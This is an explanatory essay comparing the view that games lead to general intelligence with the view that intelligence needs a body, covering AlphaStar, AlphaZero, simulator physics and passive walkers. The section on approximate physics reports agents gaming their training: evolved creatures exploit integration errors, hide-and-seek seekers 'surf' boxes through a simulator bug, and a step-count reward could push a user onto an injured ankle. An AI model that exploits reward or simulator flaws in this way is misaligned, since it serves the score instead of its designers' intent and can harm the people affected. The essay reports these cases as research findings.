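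Finally, a simulator can pause until the agent's next action arrives. The software that connected OpenAI's agent to Dota could do this, but a robot that has started to tip over keeps falling while its next action is computed.

By the time it beat the world champions, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing in training, or 770 days of calculation at a million billion operations per second. That figure covers only the updates to the neural network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Choosing actions during the practice games and running the games each took another 30%. At its peak the project used nearly 3,000 graphics processors. If each drew 250 W, they used as much power as 1,500 walking humanoids at 480 W each.

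Robots can share some of this advantage, since engineers can train a robot's policy in a data centre and then copy the finished network onto the robot. Robots and simulated agents still differ in how easily they can power the network while acting. AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, needed one high-end consumer graphics card during a match. Such a card can draw 250 W, which would be a heavy load for a humanoid robot's battery but does not affect a character in a game.

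### Limits that the makers added

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy an opponent's buildings. They control many units in real time, sometimes hundreds. People play with two hands, one mouse and a screen that shows a small part of the map. A program has none of these limits, so DeepMind had to decide which ones to impose, as OpenAI did for Dota.

| | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
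|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated play | 45,000 years | Up to 200 years per agent | Roughly 1,100 years per agent |
| Training time | 180 days, spread over 10 months | 14 days | 44 days |
| View of the game | Everything visible to its team | Everything visible to its units | Mostly what a movable camera shows |
| Delay | 217 ms on average | 350 ms on average | 110 ms, plus waits between observations averaging 370 ms |
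| Cap on actions | 7.5 per second | 50 in any 5 seconds | 22 in any 5 seconds |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Beat two professionals 5–0 each | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |

I estimated the 1,100 years from figures in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, and I assume the steps are 0.37 seconds apart. Twelve agents trained at once, each in 16,000 simultaneous matches.

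AlphaStar also had 971,000 recorded games between people to learn from, an advantage unrelated to speed. Imitating these games was enough to place it above 84% of human players before it had practised.

OpenAI simplified the game and slowed its agent's reactions. The agent played only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. In the summer of 2018 it reacted in 80 milliseconds, faster than any person. OpenAI then raised the delay to 200 milliseconds and saw no change in how it played, which suggests that its strength came mainly from teamwork. After beating the champions, it won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won and 29 teams found ways to beat it.

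### Did AlphaStar win on speed?

The first players AlphaStar beat were two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results that January, reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, not because of its clicking speed, reaction time or view of the whole map.

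Average action rates turned out to be a poor guide to speed in combat. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found in the replays that MaNa's fastest five seconds in one game came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders. AlphaStar's bursts came in battle, where each action mattered. On 14 occasions it averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat, and even its slowest win over MaNa included a burst of nearly 500. In 15 games between human professionals, combat peaks mostly fell between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450.

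Korzekwa thought that speed probably decided the matches, but he couldn't settle the question, partly because separating useful actions from idle clicking takes judgement. DeepMind's main counter-evidence was a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and still earned nearly the same rating. It earned that rating against other AlphaStar agents, which were just as fast, so the rating is weak evidence about the effect of speed. MaNa beat a camera version in a live match, though that version had trained for only seven days and he had found a flaw in how it managed its units.

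DeepMind then tightened the limits with advice from TLO. The later AlphaStar had to use the camera, and each camera movement counted towards the 22 actions it was allowed. It reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three of the game's races. In DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), TLO called its play fair, while MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. AlphaStar's results show that a program can play StarCraft very well at roughly human speed, but not that the earlier version would have beaten MaNa under the same limits.

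The cap also affected learning. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that a much tighter cap and a looser one both made AlphaStar weaker. They suggest that agents allowed more actions focused on perfecting skirmishes and learned a narrower range of strategies.

### When the physics is only approximate

StarCraft's code defines its rules, so an agent that learns them has learned the real game. A simulator of the physical world can be wrong, and training tends to produce agents that exploit errors that raise their scores.

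Some errors come from the way simulators handle time. They advance the world in small steps, and the simplest method, Euler integration, treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2$$

where $f$ is the number of bounces per second and $h$ is the length of the step in seconds. The correct factor is exactly 1. With one bounce a second and steps of a hundredth of a second, the weight gains about 48% in energy every second. With ten bounces a second, it gains 39% at every step.

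Fast, jerky movement therefore yields the most free energy, and simulated creatures have evolved to use it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed programs or virtual creatures by copying the best performers with random changes. In one, creatures twitched their bodies so that integration errors built up and moved them at impossible speeds. In another, the length of the time step depended on the number of cells in a creature's soft body. Some creatures evolved bodies that made the steps so long that parts of them sank into the floor between steps, and the simulator added energy when it pushed them back out.

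A badly chosen reward can produce unwanted behavior even when the simulated physics is sound. When Karl Sims, a pioneer of virtual creatures, selected for speed over the ground, he got tall towers that fell over. Gravity was working properly, but his measure of speed rewarded falling.

Baker and colleagues found a subtler problem in hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there. After 380 million rounds, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. A person standing on a box can't do this, since pushing the box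 forward means pushing themselves back. The hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes too.

A simulator error that makes a cup slightly too easy to grip would be much harder to notice than a surfing seeker, which is easy to spot on video. Researchers might discover the error only when a real robot dropped a cup.

### Contact, friction and soft materials

Grasping is difficult to simulate because contact forces change abruptly. A finger just short of a cup exerts no force on it, but after moving another fraction of a millimetre it may exert several newtons. If the simulator checks for contact every millisecond, a finger moving at one metre per second travels a millimetre between checks and may already be inside the cup. The program can push the two apart with a stiff virtual spring, but stiff springs vibrate quickly and need very short time steps. It can also calculate all the contact forces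 together so that nothing overlaps, which takes more computation at each step.

Friction complicates that calculation. Two surfaces stick until the sideways force exceeds a limit, roughly the force pressing them together multiplied by a coefficient of friction, and then they slide. Each point of contact may be sticking, sliding or separating, and a change at one point alters the forces at the others. Ten points allow 59,049 combinations, although good algorithms don't try them all. The laws of motion alone may not determine a single answer, because four rigid fingers can share the weight of a cup in many ways. The coefficient of friction also varies with moisture, dirt and wear, so a programmer has to guess it.

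A simulator can describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup with six numbers, but it needs far more for a sponge, which can bend into any shape. If it divides the sponge into a grid with ten cells along each side, it has to track 1,331 corner points, or nearly 4,000 coordinates. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many cells, and common methods then need time steps half as long, so the work increases 16-fold.

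Simulators therefore trade accuracy against the speed that makes them attractive. Baker and colleagues kept their simulated world fast by making the agents spheres and replacing grasping with a single command that attached the nearest object to the agent.

### Simulators learned from recordings

A simulator can also learn its rules from recordings, and researchers then call it a world model. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GameNGen, which learned from recorded play how to respond to a player's actions, and Dreamer 4, which trains a policy inside a learned environment.

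MIRA is a recent example from the American company General Intuition and the French laboratory Kyutai. i-SCOOP reports that it learned from 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a football game played with cars, and generates four-player matches at 20 frames a second. General Intuition describes such models as a gym in which agents can fail cheaply. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a world from a written description. When it came out in August 2025, it ran at 24 frames a second, and its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes.

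A world model can imitate things that nobody knows how to program, but it gives up some of the advantages of an ordinary simulator. MIRA runs in real time at 20 frames a second, so $k$ is about 1 and gathering a large amount of experience requires many copies of a large network. A model can run faster if it predicts a compressed summary of the scene instead of the picture. A world model also has no exact list of objects, so something that leaves the screen may have changed when it comes back. Luo and colleagues count lasting, consistent state among the less established abilities of learned worlds.

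Learned simulators have errors too. A wall in a world model is solid only because players in the recordings stopped at walls, and an agent in training will try things that no player did. Luo and colleagues note that policies can exploit such errors. MIRA's recordings came from Rocket League, so even a perfect copy would reproduce the game's physics, including any simplifications its programmers made.

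### Putting the limits back

Programmers can write most of a robot's limits into a simulator, so leaving them out is a choice. A simulated battery is a number that falls at each step by the energy used, and the attempt ends when it reaches zero. Motor heat is another number, which the program raises or lowers at each step. To add a delay, the program holds each action in a queue for a few steps. Some researchers add physical limits like these to see how they change what an agent learns.

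Simulation designers can include only the physical limits they know how to calculate, and these may not cover the effects of a worn gear or a wet cup. A simulated battery restricts the agent only within a single attempt. When it runs out, the program restarts with a full one, whereas the owner of a real robot has to wait for it to charge. The program can also run in as many copies as the data centre can hold.

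## The view that games lead to general intelligence

Supporters of the games view think abilities developed through cheap, repeatable practice in a simulator will eventually be useful outside it. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, compared games to the fruit flies that geneticists breed. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), he imagined someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to study elephants instead, because elephants are far more useful. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks, cost little to feed and fit by the thousand into a bottle.

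### The case for games

Proponents claim that every ability that makes up general intelligence is useful in some game. A program can practise games quickly and cheaply, and its score shows whether it is improving. They conclude that if one learning method works on enough different games without being adjusted for each, it must be fairly general, and researchers can then apply it to more important problems.

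Schaul and colleagues defend the claim that games are varied by comparing several of them. A chess player sees the whole board, but a Battleships player can't see the enemy fleet and has to remember earlier shots to guess where the ships are. A few numbers describe a poker hand, whereas a single image from the shooting game Halo takes several megabytes. Designers also grade the difficulty of games because they want people to learn by playing. A beginner can score a few points and an expert can still improve, so a learning program gets useful feedback at every level.

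Supporters differ over what would count as success. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application* (2000), Laird and van Lent objected that hardly anyone was working directly on machines with all the capabilities of humans. They proposed pursuing that goal in computer games, whose worlds were becoming more realistic and whose characters more intelligent. They would count a computer-controlled character with the full range of human abilities as success, while Schaul and colleagues would look for a high average score over games drawn at random.

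Demis Hassabis, a former game developer who co-founded DeepMind, wanted results outside games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) hoped that their game-playing algorithm would help researchers make discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the board game Go, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, aimed higher in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wanted agents that learn mainly from their own experience and surpass every human in many fields.

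### From Atari to Go and chess

The main evidence for the view that games lead to general intelligence is a series of DeepMind systems, each of which worked without some kind of human help that earlier game-playing programs had used. The total amount of help didn't shrink at every step, because the later systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were given the rules of their games, while DQN was not.

| System | What its designers removed | What they still supplied |
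|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Hand-made descriptions of the screen | Pixels, joystick actions and the score |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Records of human games | The rules and symmetries of Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Methods specific to Go | The rules of each game |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, within its search | Legal moves in the current position, and the score |

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The researchers used the same settings for every game but trained a new network for each. Kumaran and Hassabis measured DQN's performance on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. It scored above 75% on more than half the games and beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so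 that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. DQN stored its past play and trained on samples of it, a technique called experience replay, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched this off.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). AlphaGo first learned by imitating the moves of strong human players, then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and started from random play. It surpassed every earlier version, according to *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a history of Google DeepMind's research on games.

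AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the techniques that relied on Go's symmetry and used almost identical settings for all three games. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate practice games.

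From AlphaGo to AlphaZero, the programs grew stronger as their designers removed human knowledge, which is good evidence that the learning method is general. But Silver and colleagues used that method to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. No copy used what another had learned, and the copy that plays chess can't play Go.

### Self-play with tree search on a small board

AlphaZero combines a neural network that predicts good moves with a search that checks those predictions by examining the moves that could follow. A game of noughts and crosses shows how the two improve each other. In this position it is X's turn, and A, B and C mark the empty squares.

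$$
\begin{array}{c|c|c}
A & \text{X} & B \\ \hline
C & \text{O} & \text{X} \\ \hline
\text{X} & \text{O} & \text{O}
\end{array}
$$

O threatens to complete a diagonal at A. If X plays there, X blocks the diagonal and threatens to win at both B and C, and O can stop only one of these. If X plays B or C instead, O wins at A.

Suppose a poorly trained network gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.5 and C 0.3, so it favours B, a losing move. It also estimates the result of the game from each position, where 1 is a win for X, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss. Suppose it estimates 0 for every unfinished position.

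The program now runs a series of simulations, each of which follows one possible line of play. For the first move of each line, it picks the square with the highest value of

$$
Q + 1.25\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}
$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that began with that move, or 0 if there were none. $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of $N$ over all the moves. The formula comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), but leaves out a term that barely matters in a small search. $Q$ raises the score of moves that have done well so far, and the rest of the formula raises the score of moves that the network rates highly but the search has tried relatively little. If moves tie, the program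 takes the one with the highest $P$.

The program chooses O's replies in the same way, but from O's point of view. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to its tree and uses the network's estimate as the result, or the true result if the game is over. It then updates the averages for every move that led to the position. If the network gives O's winning replies the highest probability, the first nine simulations go as follows.

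| Simulation | Line of play | Result for X | New average for X's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X at B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | X at C | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | X at B, O wins at A | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | X at A | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | X at C, O wins at A | −1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | X at A, O at B | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | X at A, O at C | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | X at A, O at B, X wins at C | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | X at A, O at C, X wins at B | 1 | 0.4 |

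Before the fourth simulation, for example, the formula gives values of −0.14 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.43 for A, so the program tries A for the first time, even though the network rated it lowest. From the eighth simulation onwards, every line that begins at A ends in a win. After 20 simulations, the program has tried A 16 times and B and C twice each. The search therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to A and 0.1 each to B and C.

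In a practice game the program picks its move using these probabilities, and then searches again for the other side with the same network. This is self-play, and it gives the program an opponent of about its own strength at every stage. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$
(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\lVert\theta\rVert^2
$$

Here $z$ is the final result and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. For each move $a$, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability and $p_a$ is the network's. The last term penalizes large values of the network's parameters, $\theta$. If X wins the practice game, the first term is 1, because the network's estimate was 0. The second term is about 1.48, and would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

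Training moves the network a little in that direction. The next search in a similar position starts from better guesses, so the same number of simulations reveals more. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move and repeated this cycle over millions of games.

### Learning the rules

The search on the small board uses the rules to determine which squares are available, what the board looks like after each move, and whether a line of three has ended the game. For MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in all three roles with a network trained on MuZero's own games.

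The network converts the current position into a set of numbers. From those numbers and a possible move, it calculates a new set, which it uses to predict good next moves, the eventual result and any points scored. Training compares these predictions, up to five moves ahead, with what happened in recorded games and the results of later searches. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

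MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also learned 57 Atari games. One version trained on each Atari game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed, and reached a median score of 731% on a scale where the human tester scores 100%.

Looking ahead helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because MuZero's model of the Atari games was less accurate. The model also allowed only one outcome for each action, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Both would be serious limitations for a robot that can't see behind a cupboard door or be sure that its grip will hold.

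### From games to science

Moufarek and Bolton write that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, "applied these foundations" from games. AlphaFold earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so it would be an impressive result for the games view if it really came from games.

AlphaFold is only loosely connected to the game-playing systems. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and it didn't use self-play or tree search. Like the game-playing systems, it used deep neural networks and a great deal of computing power, and it came from a laboratory that was used to pursuing a measurable target. Protein researchers already had such a target in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict unpublished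 structures.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, presented in 2022 and built on AlphaZero, reuses the game method directly. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. DeepMind turned the search for shorter methods into a one-player game in which each move adds a multiplication and loses the player a point. AlphaTensor found a method for 4×4 matrices that takes 47 multiplications and works in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

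AlphaProof treats mathematical proof in a similar way. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Each move is a step in a formal proof, and a proof-checking program determines whether it is valid. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million itself. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned without human examples. In 2024 AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

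*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that applied MuZero to a more practical problem, rate control in video compression. Rate control means deciding how much data to use for each part of a video.

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof are good evidence that games can be a source of methods. In both cases a computer could apply the rules exactly and check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. But no program could quickly check whether a predicted protein shape was right, so AlphaFold had to learn from decades of laboratory measurements.

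### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

McCarthy liked comparing chess to fruit flies but thought that chess had failed to live up to the comparison. In 1989 he complained that most people who built chess programs were sportsmen or makers of commercial chess machines, and that neither group was mainly interested in publishing its methods. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred flies to race. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

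McCarthy thought the contest had led researchers to abandon important ideas. Early chess programs, like human players, examined only the promising moves. Programmers gave this up around 1969, because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and computers had become fast enough to check all 40 or so possible moves. People also divide a position into parts, study each one and then consider how they interact. McCarthy argued that a person could play almost as well on a board four times as wide as on a normal one, while the programs of 1997 could not have searched deeply on it. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power strictly, perhaps to one second per move on identical machines.

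AlphaZero partly addresses McCarthy's criticism. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. Kasparov, writing about AlphaZero in *Science*, argued that chess still serves as a "laboratory of cognition". McCarthy had also considered it essential for a Go program to divide the board into parts. AlphaGo won without being programmed to do this, although its network may have learned to do something similar.

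However, McCarthy's proposed limit would not have covered most of the computing that AlphaZero needed. It applied only to thinking time during a game, and AlphaZero had already used 20,000 processor-hours generating practice games by the time it overtook Stockfish.

### Problems without rules or a score

The main objection to the view that games lead to general intelligence is that a game provides a perfect simulator and a score, and most of life has neither. Someone choosing a career can't try out a thousand careers first, and no single number can measure whether the choice was right. MuZero learns without being given the rules, but it still needs a score and a great deal of practice.

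Silver and Sutton largely accept the objection. They write that agents trained in simulations "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are numerous and hard to define. Researchers turned to language models because human text covers a huge range of tasks, although developers now train those models with reinforcement learning too. Silver and Sutton think the field lost something in the change, because a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know.

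Silver and Sutton's solution is to take rewards from measurable events in the world, which they call grounded rewards. If a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, a separate network could turn the request into a reward based on resting heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward. The assistant would keep learning for months or years. They contrast grounded rewards with asking an expert to judge advice before anyone has tried it, which stops an agent from finding strategies the expert fails to appreciate.

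Grounded rewards provide a score, but without the speed that made games attractive. A health assistant may wait weeks to learn whether its advice has lowered someone's heart rate, and it can't reset the person and try again. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could plan with a world model, which would reduce the waiting but bring back the problem of simulator errors. They also acknowledge that physical experience takes time, as in drug trials, and say that this may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

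Measurements can also be misleading. An assistant rewarded for increasing a user's step count might encourage them to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton expect feedback from users to correct such mistakes gradually, but they don't claim that it always will.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at about a billion dollars. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by one of its investors, says that the company uses reinforcement learning with no human data at all. This is stricter than the approach in Silver and Sutton's paper, where a leading example is AlphaProof, which used 100,000 human proofs. Sequoia Capital describes the goal as a machine that could derive the laws of physics from first principles.

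Google DeepMind is also looking for games that are more like the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Its SIMA 2 agent follows instructions in many three-dimensional games instead of pursuing a high score. In 2026 the company announced a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game that has run since 2003. Its thousands of players share one universe, where they trade, form alliances and fight wars with lasting consequences.

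Moufarek and Bolton want agents in this universe to learn new skills without forgetting old ones, and to remember what happened long ago. The agents should also be able to plan over weeks, months or years, and to negotiate and compete with many others at once. Success would include the agents applying what they learn to problems outside games.

The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change because players can program parts of the world. Google DeepMind says it will consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their abilities are mature. Moufarek and Bolton's account, published in August 2026, gives no results for these agents. The partnership has so far produced a help system for new players, which uses Google DeepMind's Gemini model to pass on answers from experienced players.

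EVE Online should be a better test of memory and long-term planning than Go, but it is still a program with exact rules. Its economy and politics are so unpredictable because of its human players, and the offline copy has none. The live game can't run faster than people play, so an agent would need a year to test a one-year plan in it.

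## The view that intelligence needs a body with limits

In Go, and even in EVE Online, programmers have already divided the world into objects, moves and results. People who believe intelligence needs a body with limits think it consists largely of making such divisions. They expect a machine to learn to make them by sensing and moving among real things, which resist, break and run out.

People often confuse three claims about intelligence and bodies. The first and strongest is that no machine could reach general intelligence without a body. The second is that a body helps, because it provides information, handles part of the control of movement, or makes some things easier to learn. The third is that general intelligence includes physical skill by definition, so a machine that can't make a bed doesn't have it. A single machine with general abilities but no body would disprove the first claim,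 but it wouldn't disprove the second. No experiment can settle the third, because it depends on how general intelligence is defined.

### Brooks's elephants

Most AI researchers of the 1980s assumed that intelligence works on symbols. Their programs reasoned about words such as "box" and "banana", and they expected others to eventually build the cameras and motors to connect those words to things. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that a machine's knowledge has to come from physical sensors and its goals have to end in physical action. He answered critics who said his robots couldn't handle advanced reasoning by pointing out that elephants don't play chess either, which is no reason to dismiss their intelligence.

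Brooks explained his objection to symbols in a companion essay, *Intelligence without Representation*. A programmer who tells a program that people can sit on chairs has already picked out the chairs from rooms full of shapes and shadows and ignored everything irrelevant to sitting. Brooks thought that this selection was the essence of intelligence, and that the program was left with only the easy part. His complaint applies to OpenAI Five, which received thousands of exact numbers about the heroes in view, but much less to DQN, which started from pixels.

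Brooks's robots worked without a central description of their surroundings. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. A laser system found a can and turned the robot until its arm faced it, but sent the arm no message. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped. When something interrupted a light beam between the fingers, the hand closed and the arm drew back. Herbert also took a can if a person put one between its fingers, because nothing in its program required the can to be on a desk.

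Another robot, Toto, could map the landmarks it passed and find its way back to them, so the approach wasn't limited to reflexes. But people had to write every behaviour by hand. Brooks's list of unsolved problems included automating that work and getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate.

Brooks supported the hypothesis with a timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. Since sensing and moving took nearly all of that time to evolve, he inferred that they are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once those abilities are in place. He knew the timeline could also support starting with symbols, since progress sped up after they appeared, but he rejected this reading because the symbol-based robots of his day performed worse than his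 own.

However, how long evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence of how hard that ability is to engineer. By Brooks's dates, photosynthetic plants appeared about a billion years after the first cells, yet engineers built solar cells long before they built machines that could hold a conversation.

Brooks accepted that evidence could prove him wrong. Traditional AI showed sophisticated reasoning in simple worlds, while his robots showed simple behaviour in messy ones. He wrote that both sides could only hope their methods would extend further. His method produced a robot that collected cans, but it has not led to human-level intelligence. The *HomeBody* robot uses a very different method, in which a general-purpose model makes the decisions.

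Researchers can also accept Brooks's criticism of simplified worlds without building robots. His 1991 paper *Intelligence Without Reason* named embodiment and situatedness as the two cornerstones of his approach. Situatedness means dealing directly with the world rather than with a description of it. In a 1993 reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that operating systems and databases are real environments, and that programs working in them cost less to build and test than robots. An agent that manages files on a live computer is situated, since a mistaken deletion has real consequences, but it has no physical body.

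### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving around. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". His university had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the best machine for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

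Like Brooks, Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain handle them very efficiently. Abstract thought, by contrast, may be less than 100,000 years old. People underestimate the older skills because everyone has them.

Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap. He compared the retina with machine-vision programs and estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second. Nvidia advertises roughly 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second for Jetson Thor, its computer for robots. The two kinds of operation aren't equivalent, but if his estimate was anywhere near right, robots are now clumsy for some other reason, such as a lack of sensors or suitable training data.

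The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, but AI researchers pay little attention to either kind of task. They concentrate on tasks that are easy only for people or only for computers, which makes it look as if what is hard for one is easy for the other.

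Narayanan also points out that object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough in about 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, so a task can look fundamentally hard for decades and then become much easier once researchers have enough computing power. This criticism undermines the paradox as a general law, but Moravec's comparison between choosing a chess move and physically making one was accurate when he wrote it.

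Moravec's paradox gives less support to the view that intelligence needs a body than the paradox's popularity suggests. It implies that machines will acquire physical skills late, not that reasoning depends on those skills. Moravec himself predicted that robots of the 2020s would practise a recipe many times in a simulated kitchen before cooking it.

### Bodies that do part of the work

A well-designed body can reduce the computation a task requires. Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard made this the theme of their 2006 book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*. One example from this line of research is a robot hand with elastic tendons and soft fingertips. The controller only has to send a command to close, and the soft parts deform until the fingers fit around a cup or a ball. A rigid hand needs a more exact plan for each shape.

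Some machines can walk without motors or computer control because of how their bodies are built. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes one with two legs that went down a 2.5% slope at 0.46 metres per second. While one leg supported the machine and rolled forward on a curved foot, the other swung ahead like a pendulum and landed in time to take the weight. Gravity replaced the energy the walker lost each time a foot hit the ground.

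To explain why such a machine settles into a steady pace, McGeer compared it to a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. Suppose it has energy of motion $E_k$ just after footfall number $k$. Gravity adds an amount $G$ during the next step, and the machine keeps a fraction $r$ of the total when the next foot lands:

$$E_{k+1} = r\,(E_k + G)$$

The energy stays constant when it equals $rG/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.7 and $G$ is 3 joules, the steady value is 7 joules. A push that raises the energy to 10 joules leaves 9.1 after one step, 8.5 after two and 8.0 after three. The excess over 7 joules shrinks by 30% at every step because a faster machine loses more energy when its foot lands. A machine moving too slowly gains energy in the same way, as long as it can still tip forward over its standing foot. McGeer calculated that disturbances to his walker's speed also shrank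 by 30% per step.

In *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), Collins, Ruina and colleagues added small motors to unpowered walking machines so they could walk on level ground. A robot built at Cornell University weighed 12.7 kg and used 11 W, including its computer. Its cost of transport was about 0.2, roughly the same as a person's and a sixteenth of their estimate for Honda's Asimo. The Cornell robot's control program was 68 lines long.

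A 43 cm robot built at MIT for the same project learned to walk on level ground by reinforcement learning in 10 to 20 minutes, without a simulator. Its shape already let it walk down a ramp, so it only had to learn to replace the energy the slope had supplied. Most failed attempts left it standing still rather than lying on the floor. A body that fails safely makes learning on a physical robot much easier, at least for a simple task. None of the project's three robots combined this learning ability with the Cornell machine's efficiency and the third robot's ability to cross mildly uneven ground.

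Current humanoids, by contrast, are mostly stiff machines that keep their balance with powerful motors and fast computation, according to Brooks. They can now outrun people on prepared tracks, so a robot can run fast without relying mainly on its body's mechanics for control. According to an engineer who commented on one of Brooks's essays, early versions of the walking robot Digit had fibreglass springs, but its makers can now imitate the springiness with motors and software. Engineers can therefore move work in either direction between the body and the computer, though moving it to the computer usually uses more energy.

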